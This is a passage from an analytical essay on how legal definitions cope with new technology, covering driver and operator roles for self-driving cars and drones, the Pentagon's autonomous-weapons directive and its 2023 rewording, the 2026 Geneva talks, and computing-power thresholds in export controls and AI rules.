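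Under the definitions, control involves steering, managing speed, watching the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. A driver does all of these while the car is moving. Article 34 bis leaves each country to decide who does what a driver would do once the car has stopped, and who answers for an accident. That probably made it easier for the parties to agree.

### Three roles in place of one

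The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives one country's answer, which is to split the driver's role:

- An authorised self-driving entity, which could be the manufacturer, is responsible for the way the vehicle drives. The law firm SHMA notes that a public register will identify the entity for each authorised vehicle.
- A user-in-charge is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an automated feature is engaged.
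- A licensed operator oversees vehicles that have no user-in-charge, and which may travel empty or carry only passengers or freight.

Subject to some exceptions, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives, but the Act otherwise makes that person liable as a driver. This is more careful than NHTSA's approach or the treaty's because it expressly covers the remaining duties. Someone who falls asleep drunk in the driver's seat, for example, cannot assume that the duty to be sober no longer applies because software is driving. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle without either a driver or licensed oversight, and it lets officials change or clarify older traffic laws to deal with duties that Parliament missed.

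The drawback is that people change roles during a journey. The same person is a driver until the feature engages, then a user-in-charge, then a driver again. After a collision, a court may need to know which role they had at a particular second. Parliament anticipated some of this. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must state how a feature is engaged and disengaged, where it may be used, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. The law firm Shoosmiths explains that an earlier Act, from 2018, confirmed insurers' role in compensating people hurt in accidents with automated vehicles.

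Nobody knows yet how well the split works. The provisions on users-in-charge were not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

The Act lets the human driver leave the controls, but it still requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to UN News (2026), a UN regulation of June 2026 sets a similar test. The comparison makes sense while most people drive. If most people come to rely on software, "competent" could mean much less skill than it does today, or more if only enthusiasts still drive. The safety standard for automated vehicles would then change too.

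### A drone is an aircraft

In aviation, the first dispute was over whether the machine counted as an aircraft. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small remote-controlled plane around the University of Virginia to take aerial photographs and video for a client. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fined him $10,000 under a rule that no person may operate an aircraft carelessly or recklessly. It alleged that he had flown the plane straight at someone on a pavement, through a tunnel with traffic in it, and within about 100 feet of an active heliport. A judge cancelled the fine in March 2014. He considered the plane a model aircraft and therefore not an "aircraft" under the rule, reasoning that a broader reading would let the FAA regulate paper planes.

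The National Transportation Safety Board reversed the judge's decision in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). Congress had defined an aircraft as any "contrivance" invented, used or designed for flight, and the original 1958 definition had included the words "now known or hereafter invented". Pirker argued that a device "used" for flight must carry somebody. The Board found no such condition in the text. Holmes had refused to add aeroplanes to a list of land vehicles, but the 1958 definition expressly covered machines not yet invented.

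A definition this broad is bound to cover too much. The Board answered the worry about toys by saying that the FAA could decline to bring charges or could grant exemptions, so much depends on the agency's restraint in deciding when to apply the rules. The Board then sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly.

Pirker's plane had nobody on board, but he was flying it from the ground. A rule about what a "person" may "operate" easily applied to him without reinterpreting the human role, and liability stayed with the individual at the controls.

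### Who flies a drone that flies itself?

Requiring a pilot to watch the drone no longer works when it flies itself over the horizon. Under Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules for small drones, a certified remote pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The rule was still not final on December 3, 2026, when Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a White House office had been reviewing the final version since July 10. The FAA's legal deadline to issue it was December 7. The final text may differ from the proposal.

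The FAA's proposal assigns the pilot's role to a company. DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency's plan "to shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations". The "operator" is the organisation that runs the fleet. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs within it. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, while flight coordinators oversee flights and intervene if necessary. Neither needs a pilot's certificate, and the company is responsible for their training.

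The coordinator's power to "intervene" would be limited. According to DroneXL, coordinators could give simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading, but could not fly the drone with a control stick. One coordinator could watch several drones if the manufacturer allowed it. The company would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one, so a manufacturer could, with the FAA's approval, sell a drone that flew with nobody watching. Industry groups and operators have objected that the plan removes human intervention as a safety backstop, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FAA says the industry already relies more on technology than on people to keep these flights safe.

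The supervisor's authority has changed too, although the wording has hardly changed. The FAA would make the supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. Existing US rules use nearly the same words for a pilot in command, but they apply only to the one aircraft the pilot is flying. A supervisor could hold final authority over hundreds of flights without seeing any of them.

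The absence of a drone pilot also affects the pilots of crewed aircraft. At present, drones must give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, though not near airports or in the busiest airspace. Private pilots' organisations respond that drones should be responsible for avoiding collisions. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises a related provision that bases a drone's duty to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting partly on how many people live below. Population density is a reasonable proxy for the harm a falling drone would do, but a poor one for the chance that it will hit another aircraft.

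### After a crash

The four repairs differ most in what they do with duties that have little to do with steering.

| Repair | Example | Who answers for how the vehicle moves? | Who has the driver's or pilot's other duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret the role | NHTSA's letter | The manufacturer, as before | The letter does not say |
| Abolish the requirement | Article 34 bis | Whoever domestic law names | Whoever domestic law names |
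| Split the role | UK Act | The authorised self-driving entity | The user-in-charge, if there is one |
| Assign it to a company | Proposed Part 108 | The operating company | The company and its staff |

Suppose a self-driving car in Britain knocks down a cyclist and doesn't stop. Failing to stop is part of how the car was driving, so the authorised entity should be responsible for it. The duty to give the cyclist a name and address would seem to fall on the user-in-charge, because it isn't part of driving. If the car is empty, nobody is there to give those details or call an ambulance, though the cyclist can look up the responsible company in the register. The car's records may replace the driver's account of what happened, since the UN regulation requires a system that stores safety data for the authorities.

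Under Part 108, the corresponding duty would be to tell the FAA about unplanned landings, losses of control and any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage. These are observable events, the kind LawAI recommends for AI incidents, and they leave a company less room to avoid the duty through interpretation than "serious incident" does. But the company would owe the report to the regulator, whereas a driver's duty to stop is owed to the injured person.

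Companies are better defendants than individual drivers in some ways, because they can pay large damages and correct a fault in every vehicle at once. But some penalties, such as driving bans, do not carry over easily to software. Banning a dangerous driver removes one person from the road, whereas banning a dangerous program may stop an entire fleet, including thousands of cars that have not been involved in any incident, so a regulator may hesitate to do it.

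Lawmakers and regulators have used "operator" in several incompatible senses. In Nevada's first law, the operator was the human who might intervene. NHTSA, which had long used "driver" and "operator" interchangeably, applied the term to software. In the UK Act, the operator is a licensed overseer of vehicles with no user-in-charge, and in Part 108 it is usually a company. Under a rule that "an operator must approve each target", an army using Part 108's definition could claim that a corporate procedure is enough, and one using NHTSA's could let the software approve its own targets.

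## What do "autonomous", "operator" and "target" refer to in weapons rules?

An army that followed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, could make neither argument, because the directive defines an operator as a person. The Department of Defense first issued the directive as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions require weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both also require senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

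These requirements depend on which weapons count as autonomous. The 2012 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage" targets that a human operator has selected.

### The 2012 and 2023 versions

In 2023 the department kept most of the policy but reworded many of its terms.

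| Term | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Needs no further intervention "by a human operator" | Needs no further intervention "by an operator" |
| Operator | "A person who operates a weapon system" | "A person who operates a platform or weapon system" |
| Target selection | "The determination" that a target "is to be engaged" | "The identification" of a target "for engagement" |
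| Specific target group | No definition | "A discrete group of potential targets", not a general class or type |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend as targets | Force "against" people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | No mention | Expressly excluded |

Deleting "human" from "human operator" did not change what the directive covers. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, notes in its comparison of the two versions that the new glossary defines an operator as a person. The 2012 glossary did too, so "human" was already redundant. But the word was still a safeguard, because without it only the glossary's definition prevents software from counting as an operator. Rewriting that definition would also change what counts as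 an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

The new wording of "unintended engagement" is more contentious, because the directive's stated aim is to minimise failures that could lead to such engagements. Human Rights Watch thinks the department narrowed the term. On its reading, the policy still guards against a weapon that attacks a civilian, but not against one that harms civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that the department had meant to broaden the term to cover anything a weapon targeted when it was not supposed to.

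The full definitions support neither side completely. Both include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase that Human Rights Watch leaves out of its quotations, so a strike that wrecked a water plant beside its target would still count if the damage was unacceptable. Lesser damage may no longer count, though a strict reader could have counted it under the 2012 definition. The added word "commanders" gives the official's account some support, because it seems to extend the definition to a strike that the operator intended but the commander did not.

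The department also deleted several references to "control". The 2012 version required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", but the matching sentence in the 2023 version mentions only "failures". Human Rights Watch objects that "control" is the right word for autonomous weapons because it covers both a mental judgment and a physical act. It adds that the US has repeatedly opposed the word in international talks. The official said that the department removed the word "for technical accuracy" and because it had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

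This deletion probably matters less than Human Rights Watch suggests. The old phrase was about enemies hijacking a weapon, which the 2023 version covers elsewhere as interference by unauthorised parties. The department also kept the word in the definition that matters most for people's role. A weapon that finds and tracks targets by itself counts as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained over the decision to select" them.

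Two other changes affect how strict the policy sounds. The department replaced "shall", which Human Rights Watch reads as a legal obligation, with "will". The official said this was not an intentional change, and the department's style guide does tell drafters not to use "shall". In 2012 the department said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, but in 2023 it promised only "sufficient confidence". The new standard is weaker but perhaps more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a machine will behave when an enemy is trying to fool it.

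The change that could matter most for AI, which Human Rights Watch does not discuss, is in the definition of selecting a target. In 2012, it meant determining that a target was to be engaged, which is a decision. Since 2023, it has meant identifying a target for engagement, which is closer to recognition, and software does that routinely. Both versions also let semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets" without an operator. The limit on what a machine may do therefore now depends on the difference between identifying a potential target and identifying a target for engagement, which are hard to tell apart when a program produces a ranked list.

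The Department of Defense also amended the directive in 2017, describing the changes as administrative updates to titles and references. But the amendment also removed a clause under which the 2012 version would expire in November 2022 unless the department reissued, cancelled or recertified it. This silent revision was probably harmless because, according to Human Rights Watch, a general Pentagon instruction sets a ten-year limit for all directives.

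### Who selects the target?

The directive's definitions divide an attack into roughly four steps.

1. A person activates the weapon.
2. Its sensors find and track objects, and its software picks out potential targets.
3. A person or the weapon settles on a particular object, or a specific group of objects, as the one to attack. This is selection.
4. The weapon engages the target, which can include choosing the moment to fire and steering towards it.

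A semi-autonomous weapon may do all of the second and fourth steps by itself. It becomes autonomous only if it also does the third.

Warships have carried automatic close-in guns since the 1980s. These guns can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations). A sailor switches the gun on and can override it, but the gun selects what to shoot, so it is an autonomous weapon system under both versions of the directive. It doesn't need senior review, because both versions exempt supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons do not select people as targets.

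In 2023 the Department of Defense extended this exemption to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The original exemption was easy to justify because a crew could die before a human gunner had time to react. That reasoning does not apply to a boat with no crew, so the exemption now seems to protect equipment as well as lives.

Loitering munitions are harder to classify. These are drones that circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself. A person decided when and where to launch it, but the drone selected which radar to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous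 because an operator selected the target, even though the drone could keep pursuing it if the radio link failed.

The Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, could plausibly fall into either category. They can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission without help, and Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator who can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision about each target. Two armies could therefore use the same drone as different kinds of weapon.

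The directive's two definitions do not settle such cases because a weapon can meet both. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if the forces "intended" it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The first definition depends on engineering and the second on policy, so a drone that can select targets meets both if the forces forbid that use. The 2023 version deals with part of this overlap by requiring review for weapons that have both kinds of mode, but a mode counts as autonomous only if somebody "intended" it to function that way.

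The 2012 version had a more concrete test for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which was that the weapon must not select and engage new targets by itself if communications failed. An engineer can check this by jamming a drone's radio, but can't check what the drone's owners intend. The 2023 version no longer contains this test.

Outsiders have even less evidence about whether a weapon is autonomous. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, with no data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

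The word "target" also becomes less clear as weapons take longer to reach what they attack. An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single object, and the 2023 glossary gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as every tank of one model, does not qualify. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or selecting their own targets.

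The 2023 version helps a little, because a weapon must now complete its attack within a geographic area as well as a timeframe that fit its commander's intentions. But the geographic limit does not identify which tanks inside the area belonged to the original formation.

### Software that recommends targets

When software recommends targets and a person approves them, the person selects them, at least formally, and the directive does not cover the software. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by dividing military operations into three stages. Leaders decide to start an operation, commanders choose what to attack, sometimes with AI decision-support systems, and operators then use weapons against their assigned targets. Horowitz and Kahn stress that decision-support systems belong to the second stage and "are not weapon systems". US Central Command used one such system, the Maven Smart System, in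 the 2026 war in Iran.

The 2023 version makes this explicit by excluding systems that are not weapon systems, although the 2012 version was already limited to weapons. A reasonable argument for the limit is that a list of recommended targets cannot hurt anyone until people act on it, and the weapons they use are still subject to the directive. The department's ethical principles for AI, which apply more widely, also make its personnel responsible for how they use AI.

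The directive uses "weapon system" as a proxy for machines that could take over a decision to use force. In 2012, a rule about weapons would have covered most of these machines, because the autonomy was in the weapon. Just Security warns that individual weapons may become parts of a larger network, with the autonomy elsewhere in the network. The directive requires the armed forces to test weapons against enemies who adapt, and to give operators interfaces they can readily understand. These requirements do not cover a program that has already reduced ten thousand objects to a list of forty, even if the person who approves the list changes nothing.

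Another gap appears if an AI agent approves the list, as in the last of the imaginary army's systems. The agent cannot be the operator, because an operator is a person. The drones that carry out the strikes are therefore not semi-autonomous, since no operator has selected their targets. But if the drones only fly to the coordinates they receive, they select nothing, so they may not be autonomous either. Whether they are autonomous depends on whether the agent is part of the weapon system, and the directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms.

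### How much judgment is appropriate?

Both versions of the directive require "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither defines the phrase. Human Rights Watch complains that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. A close-in gun has seconds to stop a missile, so people have to make nearly all the judgments before a sailor turns it on, while someone planning to bomb a building may have days to decide.

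"Appropriate" is a value word, like "reasonable" and "safe" in Lord Leggatt's examples, so its meaning can adapt to new machines without an amendment. But the standard can also weaken without any change to the policy. If armies get used to operators who look at each target for ten seconds, ten seconds may come to seem appropriate.

The requirement is also about design. The armed forces must build weapons that "allow" people to exercise judgment, and a screen with an approve key does this whether or not the person using it exercises any. A separate clause requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care", but "appropriate" is undefined there too.

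Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross would prefer a requirement for "meaningful human control". Just Security calls that phrase equally ambiguous. However, a person who could have exercised control but didn't would find it harder to claim they had met that requirement.

### A review that no weapon was known to have had

In 2019, more than six years after the department issued the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons but said the department was constantly discussing which ones should be reviewed.

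The simplest explanation, which the Congressional Research Service gave in 2019, is that the US was not building any weapon that needed review. This is plausible because the exemptions cover defensive guns and every semi-autonomous weapon, including many homing missiles. A homing missile that picks up its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that "maximize the probability" that its sensor will detect only the target they chose. With exemptions this broad, the department could have gone years without a review even if no one was evading the requirement.

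Developers may have deliberately chosen designs or labels that kept their weapons out of review. The definitions make this easy, since a statement of intent can put a capable drone in the semi-autonomous category. Officials who were unsure what the policy covered may also have avoided projects that came close to it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the department had begun to refer to "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining "AI-enabled".

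The spokesperson's statement, if accurate, rules out secret reviews but is consistent with all of these explanations. An unused procedure can be a warning sign that its triggering terms no longer apply to anything, but this one may have been meant for weapons that did not yet exist.

The department tried to make the process clearer in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to help officials decide which weapons need review, but no major new limits on development. The directive now calls for officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt. If the department published those records, they would help to distinguish between the explanations.

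Since 2023, an approved autonomous weapon has also needed a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets change so much that they fall outside what officials originally approved. This is a sensible precaution because a software update can give a weapon new abilities without changing its name. Human Rights Watch recalls criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first used them, unarmed, for surveillance.

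### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fell out publicly over several issues, including the use of Claude in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz and Kahn think the dispute depended partly on the difference between that phrase, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei defined it, and the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon systems". The definition in the Pentagon's directive does not include the word "fully".

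Each side had reason to prefer its own term. A company that refused to support any "autonomous weapon system", as the Pentagon defines it, would be refusing to help with ships' defensive guns. By adding "fully", the company can object to a narrower set of weapons. The Pentagon could fairly answer that it cannot easily obey a restriction its own rules do not define, and that such a restriction would give a supplier a say in how to classify weapons. But a supplier that adopted the Pentagon's term would be relying on a definition the Pentagon can rewrite.

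Horowitz and Kahn, who worked on these issues at the Pentagon, blame "semantic drift". They write that people use the same terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. In much of what they describe, different groups use a term in different senses at the same time. This is closer to the double meanings LaCroix and colleagues found in AI research than to a change over time.

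Their main claim is that autonomy is a matter of degree. They would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. The history they give supports this. In 1916 John Hays Hammond Jr. had an "electric dog" that followed light and was meant to lead to self-guiding torpedoes, and US bombs steered themselves onto bridges during the Vietnam War. They also doubt that large language models would be useful inside weapons at present, because a weapon needs narrow, predictable software that its makers can test.

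An official deciding whether a particular weapon goes to senior review needs a more definite criterion than "fairly autonomous". A rule about a matter of degree still needs a cutoff, or several levels with different requirements, like those engineers use for automation in cars. The directive already partly does this with its three categories: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous.

Writing in Just Security, Tan agrees that autonomy is a spectrum but wants the Pentagon to tighten its existing definitions. The Pentagon should, in Tan's view, explain how closely defined a specific target group has to be, using cases like the scattered tanks. It should also decide where "agentic warfare" belongs, a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan and carry out actions over many steps. More precise definitions would help with the cases Tan has thought of, but they would not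 remove open texture.

Congress may write its own rules. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, which they attribute to misunderstanding. Supporters of legislation could reply that the department wrote the directive, interprets it and can waive the senior review when it has an urgent military need. The department could not weaken a law as easily, although updating it would also be more difficult.

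### An update due in 90 days

President Trump had already ordered a revision in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, until September 3. It also requires a yearly review "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Previously, a version could remain in force for up to ten years, and the first lasted slightly longer. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 definitions are the latest known.

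The update might adopt some of the memorandum's definitions. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", so the word that the department had cut back in 2023 may return. It defines "controllability" as being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A commander who sets a goal in the morning, reads a report at night and changes the next day's orders could arguably meet that definition without seeing any targets.

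The definition of "chain of command" is stricter in that it refers to a "succession of individuals", so an AI agent that supervises other agents would presumably not be part of the chain. Under the memorandum, agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. This bears on who decides what a supplier's restrictions mean, which is the question behind the Anthropic dispute.

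### The Geneva characterisation

International negotiators have had even more trouble with the terms. A group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a description, which it calls a characterisation because it has not yet settled on a definition. Sari analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers one or more weapons combined with other technology and "operating together", if the whole is "capable" of identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

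The experts' description differs from the Pentagon's definition in three ways. It uses the term "human being", so readers can tell without a glossary that software cannot fill the role. It covers only lethal weapons, so it might leave out a ship's gun that can only shoot down missiles. It also covers equipment that works with the weapon, which could include an AI agent that approves targets from a distant server.

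The description may cover too much. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component had to be necessary for the weapon to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new wording means the same thing and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may find a target today and another may find it tomorrow, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. The word "capable" widens the description further, since it could cover equipment that only might contribute to an attack. States might then have to legally review things that are not weapons in themselves.

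The Geneva wording also differs from the Pentagon's in using "capable" rather than "intended". Suppose a person approves every target in a network that would run just as well without the approval step. The Pentagon could treat the network's weapons as semi-autonomous because it intends to use them with that approval, whereas the Geneva wording arguably covers the network already.

Developers can also respond to a definition by building something that falls just outside it, as the Soviet Union did after the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons "in orbit". If a ban covered weapons that work "without intervention by a human being", a manufacturer could add an approval key that takes half a second to press and argue that a human intervenes in every attack.

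JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's members met in November 2026 and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The convention works by consensus, and the US and Russia were among those opposed. The members instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

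*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes the overnight bargaining that produced the final wording. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The words "elaborate" and "instrument" are vague enough that states can accept the sentence whether or not they want a treaty.

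The states also disagree about whether they need new rules. Russia argues that the existing laws of war govern autonomous weapons, but most of the participating governments replied that nobody designed those laws for automated targeting decisions. Judges faced a similar choice with cloned embryos and digital newspapers and could settle it with a ruling, but the states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new text. Until they all agree, each government will keep deciding for itself how the existing laws apply to its own weapons.

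## When does a numerical threshold stop measuring what the rule cares about?

A drafter can avoid arguments over words like "autonomous" by writing a number into the rule, and two officials who apply it should then get the same answer. But in a safety rule the number is nearly always a proxy. Governments care how many calculations a computer can do because they care whether someone could use it to design a missile. Engineers can weaken the connection between the number of calculations and that danger without anyone changing the rule.

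### When a home computer became a supercomputer

In the 1990s the US government required exporters to get a licence before they sold powerful computers to certain countries. It wanted to keep potential adversaries from getting machines that would help them build weapons, while letting American firms sell everything else. To separate the two, it used a formula that scored each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The operations were "theoretical" because exporters calculated the score from the machine's design rather than by timing the machine on real work.

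The limit started at 195 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how presidents raised it.

| Year | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Sales it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 (accounts differ) | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India |
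| 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about ten years, doubling roughly once a year. It had to rise to keep ordinary computers below it. In 2001 the Pentium III, a common processor in home computers, scored between about 930 and 2,630 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, so even the slowest version scored nearly five times the original limit.

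The military value of a given score had not fallen in the same way. American engineers had designed the F-22, then the country's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A computer with that score was just as useful for designing aircraft in 2001, when anyone could buy one. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), complained that the government was raising the limit because computers had become widely available, without working out what an adversary could do with them. In effect, the limit now depended on which computers the US could still keep to itself rather than on which were dangerous.

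### Clusters

Raising the limit could deal with faster chips but not with clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share one large calculation over a network. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit was 28,000. A buyer in a restricted country could import each machine without a licence and connect them on arrival. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

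On 10 January 2001 the Clinton administration raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. On a call with reporters, one official said this was equivalent to 32 Pentium IIIs. The Pentagon had chosen the figure because relatively unskilled people could reach it by networking uncontrolled computers. The deputy defence secretary said on the same call that "computer hardware controls are no longer effective" (The White House, *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta*, 2001). The administration set a new limit anyway because a 1997 law required one in MTOPS. It asked Congress to repeal that requirement, but the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in 2003.

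The controls may still have had some use. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) mentions a Pentagon analysis from October 2001, which concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. If so, the limit still denied some buyers something they could not easily build. The State Department, however, thought clusters had made effective control impossible.

The president could raise the limit without a vote in Congress, but had to send it a report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found these reports inadequate in 2000 and 2002, and again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). After years of lagging behind the market, officials set the 2002 limit ahead of it. They justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors,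 each server scoring about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO asked the companies, only one was making such a server.

Officials also failed to update some of their thresholds. One clause exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from an extra review of licence applications. This made sense when the relevant controls began at 260 MTOPS, but after that threshold rose to 2,000 in 1998, the exemption no longer covered any controlled computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) admits that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the 500 MTOPS figure as they raised the others.

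### A better formula with the same gap

That 2006 rule finally replaced MTOPS. The old formula gave credit for simple operations that cheap chips had learned to do for multimedia, and so overstated some ordinary computers' scientific power by as much as a factor of two. It also arguably understated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once and which mattered most for weapons research. The new score, in "weighted teraflops", is the sum over all of a computer's processors of

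W × R

where R is the processor's peak rate of high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Sales to countries such as China needed a licence above 0.75.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives a score of 0.00156 for an AMD processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and performs two operations per cycle. A Cray XT3 that links 1,024 of these processors over its own network scores about 1.6, more than twice the limit. But the new formula, like the old one, does not add together the scores of computers connected by an ordinary network such as Ethernet, so a cluster of four-processor servers scores 0.00624 whether it contains two servers or two thousand.

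The new formula better measured the machines that the US could still control, but a country that was content with a cluster could ignore it. The government knew this, and set the threshold at 0.75 partly because China already had clusters among the world's fastest computers.

### Chips redesigned to fit

Home computers passed the MTOPS limit because the whole industry was improving. Manufacturers can also design a product around a limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, in October 2023, the department announced a rule that covered these chips too, and waived the usual 30-day wait before it took effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo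 warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a "cut line" to allow AI work, she would control it "the very next day".

Manufacturers can also redesign their products to avoid rules that name a technique. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. A numerical limit is even easier to design around. It gives the fair warning that Holmes wanted, so manufacturers know exactly how much to cut to stay just within it.

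### Counting the operations used in training

Rules for AI models mostly count the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, rather than the speed of the developer's computers. This avoids the problem with clusters, since spreading the work over more machines doesn't reduce the total.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 and includes any later fine-tuning in the count.

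| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023 to 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | The Commerce Department, by writing its own definition |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature, by amending the law |

A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under powers the Act gives it, without a new law. In California, a state department must recommend updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

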